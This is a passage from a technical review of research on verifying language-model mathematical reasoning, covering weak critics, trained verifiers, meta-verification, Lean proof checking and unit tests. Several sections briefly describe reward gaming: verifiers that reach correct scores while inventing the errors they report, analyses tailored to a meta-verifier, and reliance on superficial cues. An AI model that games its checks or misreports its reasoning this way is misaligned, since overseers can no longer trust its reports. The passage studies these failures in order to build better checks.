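| Hard2Verify, single steps | GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B | 86.5% and 78.1% | 8.4 | 11.2 |
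| AdvancedMathBench, verdicts only | GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% and 67.0% | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Naik and colleagues, average | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-35B | 87.7% and 76.6% | 11.1 | not reported |

The better small models trail by roughly ten points of balanced accuracy on all three tests. Older open models do much worse: Llama 3.3 70B is more than 30 points behind GPT-5 on Hard2Verify. Scores are lower overall on AdvancedMathBench, probably because its mathematics is more advanced and it excludes proofs that are easy to judge.

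A ten-point gap can still make a large practical difference. If 20% of proofs were valid, the AdvancedMathBench rates would give GPT-5.5 a precision of 42% and gpt-oss-120b 28%. Naik and colleagues found that the smaller models lagged behind the frontier models mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. Both groups rejected correct proofs at about the same rate.

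The prompt could matter more than the model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it made the model reject many correct proofs. With general prompts, small models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it. One specialised prompt made use of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needed any substantial repair.

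gpt-oss-120B detected 137 of 140 errors with at least one of 12 prompts found by an automated search. It detected 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Like coverage for generators, the combined figure shows that the model can find the error given enough attempts. A user would still have to tell the valid objections from the false ones, and the model rejected over a third of correct proofs with some of these prompts.

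To get usable verdicts, Naik and colleagues combined five runs of a general prompt with one run each of seven specialised prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 runs approved it. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, similar to the frontier models. They had tuned the combination only on gpt-oss-120B, so the prompts evidently address weaknesses that several models share.

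The comparison gives the small models 12 calls per proof and the frontier models one. It also doesn't separate the proofs by the strength of the model that wrote them, so a small verifier might match Gemini 3.1 Pro on this mixture and still do worse on proofs by the best generators.

### Critiques instead of verdicts

A weak model that can't reliably judge an answer may still suggest something worth checking. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the weak model supplied labels for the strong one to learn from. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use the weak model only as a critic. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model reads the comment and revises its answer. Even a vague suggestion, such as to check a boundary case, can help. If the critique is wrong, the strong model can in principle ignore it.

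One set of experiments paired Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic on graduate-level science questions and on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions. Another paired Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on 60 AIME problems, of which the critic alone solved 40.0%.

| Test | One answer | One revised answer | Coverage of 16 answers | Coverage of 8 revised answers |
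|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The last two columns use the same number of answers from the strong model, because each revised answer requires a first draft. The gain is large for instruction following and small for science. On AIME, one revised answer solved two more problems than one plain answer, but eight revised answers covered one fewer problem than 16 plain ones.

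It isn't clear how much the critiques contributed, because Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. One of their comparisons suggests that most of the benefit on IFEval came from revising itself. Where a critique had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, they reused it for all 16 answers to the same question. Coverage was still 88.0%, compared with 90.8% when each answer had its own critique and 77.8% without revision. On the science questions, reusing a critique this way removed the whole gain, so the quality of the critique seems to matter more there.

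They also trained the strong model to behave as if it had read the critique, using only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. The average score rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7% on IFEval. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Filtering for correct revisions requires known answers or another reliable check, which would be missing if the task were too hard for anyone to judge. Even without training, a critique doesn't show whether the revised answer is right.

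### Referring doubtful cases to a stronger check

A weak verifier can also decide the easy cases and leave the rest to an expert, a larger model or an experiment. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when this is worthwhile. Let $w$ be the weak verifier's score and assume that it is calibrated, so that among answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct. Let $q$ be the overall share of correct answers. If the strong check costs 1, the expected costs of the other two choices are

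$$\text{accept: } \lambda_1 \frac{1-w}{1-q}, \qquad \text{reject: } \lambda_2 \frac{w}{q},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the penalties for accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The best policy takes the cheapest option for each answer. Suppose half of the answers are correct, $\lambda_1 = 5$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$. Accepting costs $10(1-w)$, which is less than 1 when the score is above 0.9, and rejecting costs $4w$, which is less than 1 when it is below 0.25. Everything in between goes to the strong check.

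To save effort, a verifier has to be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every answer a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here, but it would refer every case.

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as results from the strong check come in. Suppose the target is to accept at most 5% of wrong answers. When the strong check finds a wrong answer with a score above the acceptance threshold, that threshold rises. When it finds one with a score below, the threshold falls by one-nineteenth as much, other things being equal. These movements balance when 1 in 20 wrong answers has a score above the threshold. The algorithm also sends a few confidently judged answers to the strong check at random, because an excess of accepted wrong answers would otherwise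 go undetected.

The paper proves that both error rates stay within their targets, apart from a margin for limited data, whatever the quality of the weak verifier or the order of the questions. In experiments on mathematics and step-by-step puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as using the strong check every time, but used it much less often.

The guarantee limits errors but not how many answers are referred to the strong check. As a generator improves and its wrong answers start to receive high scores, the acceptance threshold has to rise, and more answers are referred. The error target also applies to the average over all questions, so the accepted errors could be concentrated among the hardest ones. Finally, the method treats the strong check as always right. For an olympiad proof by a frontier model, an expert might need another 90 minutes to come close to that standard.

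## Training a verifier to exceed its base model

A trained verifier can catch errors its base model misses only if training supplied something the base model lacked or wasn't using, such as reference solutions, expert judgments or the combined results of many checks. If the verifier learned only from many checks by its base model, the base model could presumably catch the same errors by checking each solution many times.

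### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A model that can't find the mistake in a solution can often find it when it has a correct solution to compare. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this to train verifiers without human feedback. Their verifier works in a loop with a generator:

1. The generator writes a solution.
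2. The verifier accepts or rejects it and writes feedback.
3. After a rejection, the generator revises the solution using the feedback, and the loop returns to step 2.
4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the rounds run out.

Training uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the problem $x$, the generator's attempt $y$ and a reference solution $y^*$. The student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and at each word the training moves its probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. The loss is

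$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y) \,\|\, V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}(\theta).$$

$V_\theta$ is the student and $V^*$ the teacher. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the student when its verdict matches the answer key.

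The bakery solution computes 96 − 36 as 50. The teacher has a reference that gives 60, so after the words "Step 2 is" it might put a probability of 90% on "wrong", while the student puts 20% on it. Training raises the student's probability. At test time the student has no reference, so it has to detect the bad subtraction from the problem and the attempt alone. The student can't learn some of the teacher's feedback this way. If the teacher writes "the answer should be 12" because it read 12 in the reference, the student can't reproduce that without solving the problem.

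Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They tested it on two groups of about 150 mathematics problems that it rarely solved. In the "hard" group it succeeded on fewer than 20% of attempts, and in the "hardest" group it failed all 32 attempts at each problem. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, then ran 32 loops of up to 20 rounds on each remaining problem.

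On the hardest problems, loops with the trained verifier ended in a correct answer 5.5% of the time, about twice the rate with the untrained verifier. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, was correct 2.7% of the time with one attempt and no verifier. On the hard problems, loops with the trained verifier were correct 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the untrained verifier and 17.8% for Qwen3-32B.

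The comparison with the larger model favors the small pair, which could write up to 21 solutions and 20 reviews per problem while the large model wrote one solution. The pair outperformed the larger model on the hard problems even with the untrained verifier. The comparison between the trained and untrained verifiers is fairer because both had the same generator and the same limit on rounds.

The gains were much larger on science questions from SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science:

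| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The 235-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 32-billion one, so size is a poor guide to performance on these questions. SciKnowEval also contains many multiple-choice questions. If the test set did too, some of the gain could come from rejection alone, since a generator that keeps choosing the same wrong option has to choose another when the verifier rejects it.

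Training also improved smaller verifiers. Before training, verifiers with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters were no more useful to the 8-billion generator than its own checks. After training, the 4-billion verifier brought the generator's score on the hard mathematics problems to 26.4%, almost as high as with the trained 8-billion verifier. With the trained 1.7-billion verifier, the generator scored 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion verifier.

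### Which part of the training mattered

Access to an answer key was not enough by itself. When Wu and Raghunathan rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts, the loop improved only marginally. Fine-tuning the student on feedback written by the teacher brought no gain. They explain that the student then trains only on the teacher's sentences, but at test time it has to continue its own, and once these drift from the teacher's, it faces text unlike anything it trained on. In the successful version, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it word by word.

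The trained verifier gave better verdicts and better feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with correct ones from the answer key and varied only the feedback. On the hard problems, the untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare message that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's feedback raised it by another 3.2 points.

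When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained verifier's precision was three to five times the base verifier's, so it had not simply become stricter. It also chose better among independent samples from every generator tested.

In one example, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 before it. The generator's solution gave the limit as the plain average of the first 2,020 terms, about 1,010. The correct limit is 1,347, because the later terms in that starting block count for more. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. In another example, the trained verifier correctly rejected a solution about a slow watch but contradicted itself, marking an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then giving 140 hours as the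 correct time.

The method needs training problems with known solutions, which rules out training directly on open research problems or any task where nobody can write a trustworthy reference solution. The trained verifier needs no reference, so it could still be useful on such problems if its skill carries over from solved ones. The experiments don't test whether it does, because the training and test problems came from the same sources and difficulty groups.

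### Feedback that improves the generator's first answer

Wu and Raghunathan then kept the trained verifier fixed and trained the generator while it used the verifier's feedback to revise its solutions. They call this verifier-in-the-loop training. They started from a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems could no longer improve. The generator's reward still came from the answer key, so it got no reward for a wrong solution that the verifier accepted.

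These are the averages over the two groups of mathematics problems:

| Further training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The first answer improved although the generator had no verifier at that point. It rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. Running ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps brought nothing. (A step with several rounds of writing probably takes more computation than an ordinary step, so this comparison may favour the loop.)

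Most of that improvement didn't depend on the trained verifier. A generator trained on its own feedback, without any reference solutions, achieved about four-fifths of the gain in first answers. The trained verifier made a bigger difference after 20 rounds, when its better feedback had accumulated.

### Rewarding a verifier for the right score

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so expert judgment is the natural source of labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier for natural-language proofs from expert labels. They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

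The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems it finds and predicts the expert's score. If the expert gave $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the response has the required format.

This reward depends only on the score the verifier predicts, not on its reasons. Suppose an expert gives the bakery solution a 0 because of the subtraction. A verifier that predicts 0 because it objects to 8 × 12 = 96 gets full marks, even though that step is correct. Training on this reward alone can therefore produce a verifier that correctly gives flawed proofs low scores but invents the errors it reports, which would make its reports useless to anyone trying to repair the proofs.

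Shao and colleagues added a second check, meta-verification, to deal with this. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported errors were real and justified the predicted score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores. The verifier then trained on the product

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

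If the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0 because its objection to 8 × 12 = 96 is false, the reward is 0, no matter how accurate the predicted score is.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The verifier had been trained to raise this same quality score, so some of the increase could reflect analyses tailored to what the meta-verifier scores highly. The unchanged accuracy also means that meta-verification improved the explanations without helping the verifier catch more flawed proofs.

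The generator learned to assess its own proofs under a similar scheme. It wrote a proof and then an analysis of it, and its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the analysis. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it says so with accurate reasons, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

### Replacing the expert with many checks

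As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot and expert labelling became slower. Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the system runs several meta-verifications and keeps the analysis if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
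4. If no analysis survives as a legitimate objection, the proof gets a 1.
5. Otherwise the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

If a single analysis finds a flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it about 97% of the time. Sixteen analyses will also raise more false alarms, so the procedure needs meta-verification. Confirming a reported error should be easier than finding it, because the meta-verifier only has to check one claim. Training on the resulting labels then teaches the verifier to find flaws in a single analysis that it previously found only 20% of the time.

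The procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. The procedure fails when a proof has a flaw that the verifier never detects. Every analysis then passes the proof, the proof is labeled 1, and the next verifier trains on that wrong label. More analyses of the same kind can't fix this.

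Shao and colleagues had experts grade the final system on competition problems:

| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half.

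Two other results rely on the verifier's own grades. By those grades, the model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national competition, and its proofs of olympiad shortlist problems improved over successive revisions. The comparison probably overstates the model's lead, because only this model was trained to raise the verifier's scores. The improvement over revisions has a similar weakness, because the model revised its proofs until they met standards it had learned from the same verifier.

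The contest scores came from a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in total. The search then paired the best proofs with mostly critical analyses of them to generate revisions, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. The same model wrote and checked everything. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

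That is good evidence that the generator and verifier together can solve very hard problems. It is weaker evidence about whether the verifier exceeds its base model, because the generator was also heavily trained and Shao and colleagues don't report the same search with an untrained verifier.

### Does meta-verification help?

Wu and Raghunathan tried a version of meta-verification on Qwen3-8B. They didn't have access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they had GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's feedback. Training the verifier on those grades barely improved the loop.

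These results don't directly contradict each other, because Shao and colleagues report better explanations with unchanged score accuracy, while Wu and Raghunathan measured how many problems the loop solved. But better explanations should help a generator revise, as the experiment with perfect verdicts suggests. If GPT-5.2's grades had greatly improved the feedback, the loop should have solved at least somewhat more problems.

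GPT-5.2 may have been too weak a substitute for DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it wasn't trained on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses, as the meta-verifier was. A single grade for a whole piece of feedback also gives a small model little guidance about which sentence was wrong. Qwen3-8B improved when a teacher corrected it word by word, and a much larger model might learn from a grade alone. Neither paper tests these explanations.

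Kong and colleagues used a third version when they trained Intern-S2-Preview to check proofs. Their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, could read the expert's annotation of each proof. It only had to compare two analyses, and its grades agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The table breaks down the improvement on their 94 held-out proofs, counting verdicts only. The last two rows add one change at a time:

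| Training | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 32.7% | 66.4% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 27.9% | 69.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 20.2% | 68.3% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 23.0% | 79.2% | 79.1 |

Rewarding explanations raised F1 by 2.6 points, but with only 94 proofs that is a difference of a few verdicts, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The direction is consistent with a meta-verifier helping most when it has information that the verifier lacks. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was trained on expert grades and Kong and colleagues' had access to expert annotations, while GPT-5.2 relied on its own judgment.

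The balance of the training data mattered much more. Most of the expert-annotated proofs contained errors, so the verifier learned to reject too many proofs. Adding 1,200 repaired proofs raised F1 by almost 13 points.

### New ability, or better use of the old one?

A verifier might score higher after training only because it has become stricter, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. A higher score therefore doesn't show that it can now find errors that were beyond its base model. ThinkPRM probably gained much of its advantage by learning to finish its checks. Naik and colleagues got a model to catch nearly every error just by varying the prompt.

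To tell the difference, one has to let the base model check each solution many times and choose a sensible rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a base model objects to a certain kind of error in 30% of its checks and to correct solutions in 5%, and that the checks are independent:

| Rule for rejecting a solution | Errors caught | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 30% | 5% |
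| At least 9 of 16 checks object | 3% | 0% |
| At least 3 of 16 checks object | 90% | 4% |

A majority vote makes the base model appear to miss almost all of these errors, although its objections contain enough information to catch nearly all of them. A trained verifier that catches 90% of them in one check, with 4% false alarms, saves 15 checks but has not gained an ability in this sense. But if the base model objects to some error no more often than it objects to correct solutions, no voting rule will find that error, so a verifier that catches it after training has gained a new ability.

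A decisive experiment would give the base model its best available prompt and as much verification compute as the trained verifier. It would compare their true positive rates at every false positive rate, on problems from a different source than the training data. It would count an error as detected only if the explanation identifies the step that is actually wrong. Repeating the comparison with a much larger compute budget for the base model would show whether the trained verifier catches errors that the base model almost never catches.

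Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They trained Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, on about 3,000 proofs with human labels, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. They then compared it with the original model, taking a majority vote among five checks for each model. The main test used 204 competition proofs, few of them correct. F1 in this table is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. The last column shows results on solutions to final-answer problems. Half of these solutions are correct, so guessing gives 50%.

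| Prompt and training | Precision, proofs | TPR, proofs | F1, proofs | Precision, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100% | 37.2 | 60.4% |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 | 64.9% |
| Milder prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 | 62.6% |
| Stricter prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 | 66.3% |

With the milder prompt, training seems to have nearly doubled the score. But the untrained model did just as well with a stricter prompt, and training with that prompt made it slightly worse on this test. Precision on final answers rose by one or two points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mostly calibrated the model and perhaps taught it to recognise a careless style, such as missing justifications. They suspect a larger and harder training set would do more.

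This is strong evidence about one fairly small training run. The labels were also noisy because the human graders were right only about 90% of the time.

Mahdavi and colleagues also show that training can raise a score without improving verification. A tiny classifier that worked from a numerical summary of each proof reached 75% accuracy on held-out proofs from the same collection, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4. Even a rule that mostly looked for the word "triangle" and for dividing lines between sections reached 65%. Both cues were related to correctness, because "triangle" signals geometry, where language models often fail, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often used dividing lines. A trained verifier can learn such cues, so a gain on proofs from the training source doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

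Extra computation can produce labels for training a verifier without people or an answer key. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times, then trained verifiers using the majority verdict on each step as its label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority verdicts matched the hand labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for single checks.

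In one version, the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, labelled them and served as the verifier's base model. Training on its voted labels gave an F1 of 65.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.8 for training on labels from single checks. The training used no outside information, so the gain came from distilling many checks into one. This compares two sets of training labels; Rahman and colleagues don't compare the trained verifier with its base model using 16 votes at test time.

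With a 32-billion-parameter labeller, voted labels scored 67.5, while labels the same model produced after seeing the correct answer scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer distracted the labeller, which accepted flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't. Wu and Raghunathan got good results from showing their teacher the solution, so extra information seems to help more when it relates to the reasoning than when it only gives the result.

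The evidence for new ability is more indirect. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures how often a verifier scores a correct candidate above an incorrect one. A verifier's strictness doesn't affect this measure, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. On hard geometry problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter verifier ranked 81% of pairs correctly, compared with about 92% for a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier and about 93% for trained 32-billion-parameter ones. Using the verifiers' scores to choose answers gave 53.4% accuracy with the small trained verifier and 47.3% with the large untrained one, compared with 42.9% for a majority vote. The small verifier needed training on hard problems of the same kind to beat the large untrained one. After training only on easy and medium problems, it reached 46.2%, slightly below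 the large model.

Kong and colleagues' final training step is also hard to explain as a change in strictness. Their first reward mostly traded one kind of error for the other, lowering the acceptance rate for flawed proofs by 16 points and for valid proofs by 11. After the final step, which used repaired proofs, both rates were better than the base model's. But the training and test problems overlapped, so the verifier may have learned facts about those problems rather than a general skill. Requiring eight checks to agree improved the results further, but only the trained verifier got eight checks, so this gain doesn't settle whether it learned a general skill either.

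The newest attempt, *LeanPRM* (October 2026), takes its step labels from a formal proof checker. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for an equal number of steps on different data:

| Training | LeanPRM's own test | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
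| Formally checked labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

(The first column is the share of proofs with every step labelled correctly. The next two give balanced accuracy on whole solutions, and the last gives F1.)

Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't improve its verification. So reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't by itself make a model a better verifier. In the other direction, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that models trained only to judge their own answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The paper attributes this to the models getting better at noticing a doubtful solution while writing it, which could be a new skill or an existing habit that training strengthened.

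The gain on Hard2Verify probably overstates how much the model's judgment improved. The untrained model scored 37.1%, worse than guessing, which suggests that something other than poor judgment lowered its score. Responses in the wrong format count as errors, and training teaches the format. The 12.6-point gain on IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by people, is more credible because the base model started just above chance. Using the trained verifier to select proofs helped only modestly. When it chose among 16 proofs, 35.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 32.4% for random choice. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 80.7% and 85.4% on the same benchmark without special training.

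Neither *LeanPRM* nor Wu and Raghunathan report how the base model does with repeated checks. Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier was far more precise at the same acceptance rate, so greater strictness can't be the whole explanation. But Qwen3-8B might still have found the same flaws some of the time. The teacher was Qwen3-8B with a reference solution, so the model could already describe the flaws when it had that solution to compare against. We still don't know whether it could also have found them without one, in one check out of 50.

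## Proof checkers, tests and tools

Most of the verifiers discussed so far were language models, whose verdicts can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. A proof checker applies fixed rules instead. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a short list of rules. The kernel can't solve olympiad problems, but it can check a proof from any generator, and a convincing style doesn't affect its verdict.

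This guarantee holds only if the kernel has no bugs and the proof doesn't add axioms of its own. The second condition is easy to check because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including the placeholder that marks an unfinished step.

### What a formal statement leaves to judge

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. One way to state this in Lean is:

```lean
theorem A : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
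```

For every natural number $n$, there is a prime $p$ larger than $n$. To prove it, let $p$ be a prime factor of $n! + 1$. If $p$ were no larger than $n$, it would also divide $n!$, and therefore the difference, 1, which no prime divides. Lean's kernel rejects a proof that leaves any of these claims unjustified, including the claim that $n! + 1$ has a prime factor.

The next statement changes a single symbol, and this time the proof is included:

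```lean
theorem B : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p :=
  fun _ => ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The "and" has become "if … then", so $p$ only has to be prime if it is larger than $n$. The number 2 always works because it is prime. Lean rightly accepts the proof, but theorem B doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes, and somebody has to notice the mismatch.

That person can skip the proof, however long, and read only the statement and the definitions behind it. Definitions can still be misleading. For example, 3 minus 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. Even published benchmarks contain such mistakes. The Lean package index Reservoir lists a version of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, "with corrections to formalizations".

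Informal proofs can fail in a different way, by leaving out the hardest step. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. They report that every proof relied on at least one important claim it did not justify. In one proof, the model called a false claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from there. Lean would have required a proof of that claim or listed it as an extra axiom. Eight proofs by one older model don't show how common such gaps are.

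### Tests cover only the inputs they run

Unit tests don't depend on a model's judgment either, but they check a program only on the inputs that someone chose. This function is supposed to return the median of a list:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The median function returns 5 for [5], 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 7 for [9, 7, 8, 1, 2], so it passes three reasonable tests. But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of the correct median, 2.5. The tests don't catch this error because they all use lists of odd length.

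If a wrong program fails on a share $q$ of inputs, it passes $k$ random tests with probability $(1-q)^k$. If a fault affects half of all inputs, three random tests miss it 12.5% of the time. If it affects one input in 10,000, even a hundred tests miss it 99% of the time. Missed faults limit accuracy when a system keeps sampling programs until one passes.

A formal proof could show that the function is correct for every non-empty list, but the proof would still depend on the definition of "median". If someone defined the median as the middle element, or the upper of the two middle elements, the faulty function would be provably correct.

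### When a model writes the check

Writing a formal statement or a set of tests takes work, so researchers have started to leave it to models. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a separate Python verifier for each of 4,707 false conjectures. They made each conjecture by removing one condition from an undergraduate theorem. For instance, "every prime larger than 2 is odd" would become "every prime is odd". A generator proposes a counterexample, here 2, and the verifier tests whether it meets the remaining conditions (2 is prime) and breaks the conclusion (2 is not odd).

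One member of the team judged 177 proposed counterexamples independently:

| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 99 | 2 |
| Invalid counterexample | 2 | 74 |

The paper's "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the share of accepted answers that were invalid (1 minus the precision). The false positive rate in this sample is 2/76, or 2.6%. With only 101 accepted answers, the true share of invalid ones could plausibly be as high as 7%.

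Zouak and colleagues traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty verifier. But they audited the verifiers' decisions, not the code, which they say uses shortcuts that are incomplete in theory. The audit therefore shows only that the verifiers worked on the kinds of answers these models gave. If a generator produced unusual answers, the shortcuts might get some of them wrong.

### When a model chooses what to compute

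A verifier can also use a reliable tool while making the final judgment itself. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to check solutions in two directions. The forward check follows the solution from the problem to the answer, and the backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions of the problem. In both, the model plans its checks, runs Python when it needs a calculation, and gives a verdict. The researchers first trained it on about 15,000 examples whose verdicts matched the answer key, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000.

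Python would catch the bakery solution's bad subtraction, but not a misread bag size. The backward check is meant to catch such misreadings, but it depends on the model's reading of the problem rather than on Python.

These are the results when each verifier chose among 128 solutions. Gaokao 2023 is a set of Chinese university entrance questions.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
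|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, 8 billion parameters | 87.6% | 53.8% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| ORM, 70 billion | 91.5% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion | 95.4% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without tools | 92.2% | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, 4 billion | 93.3% | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

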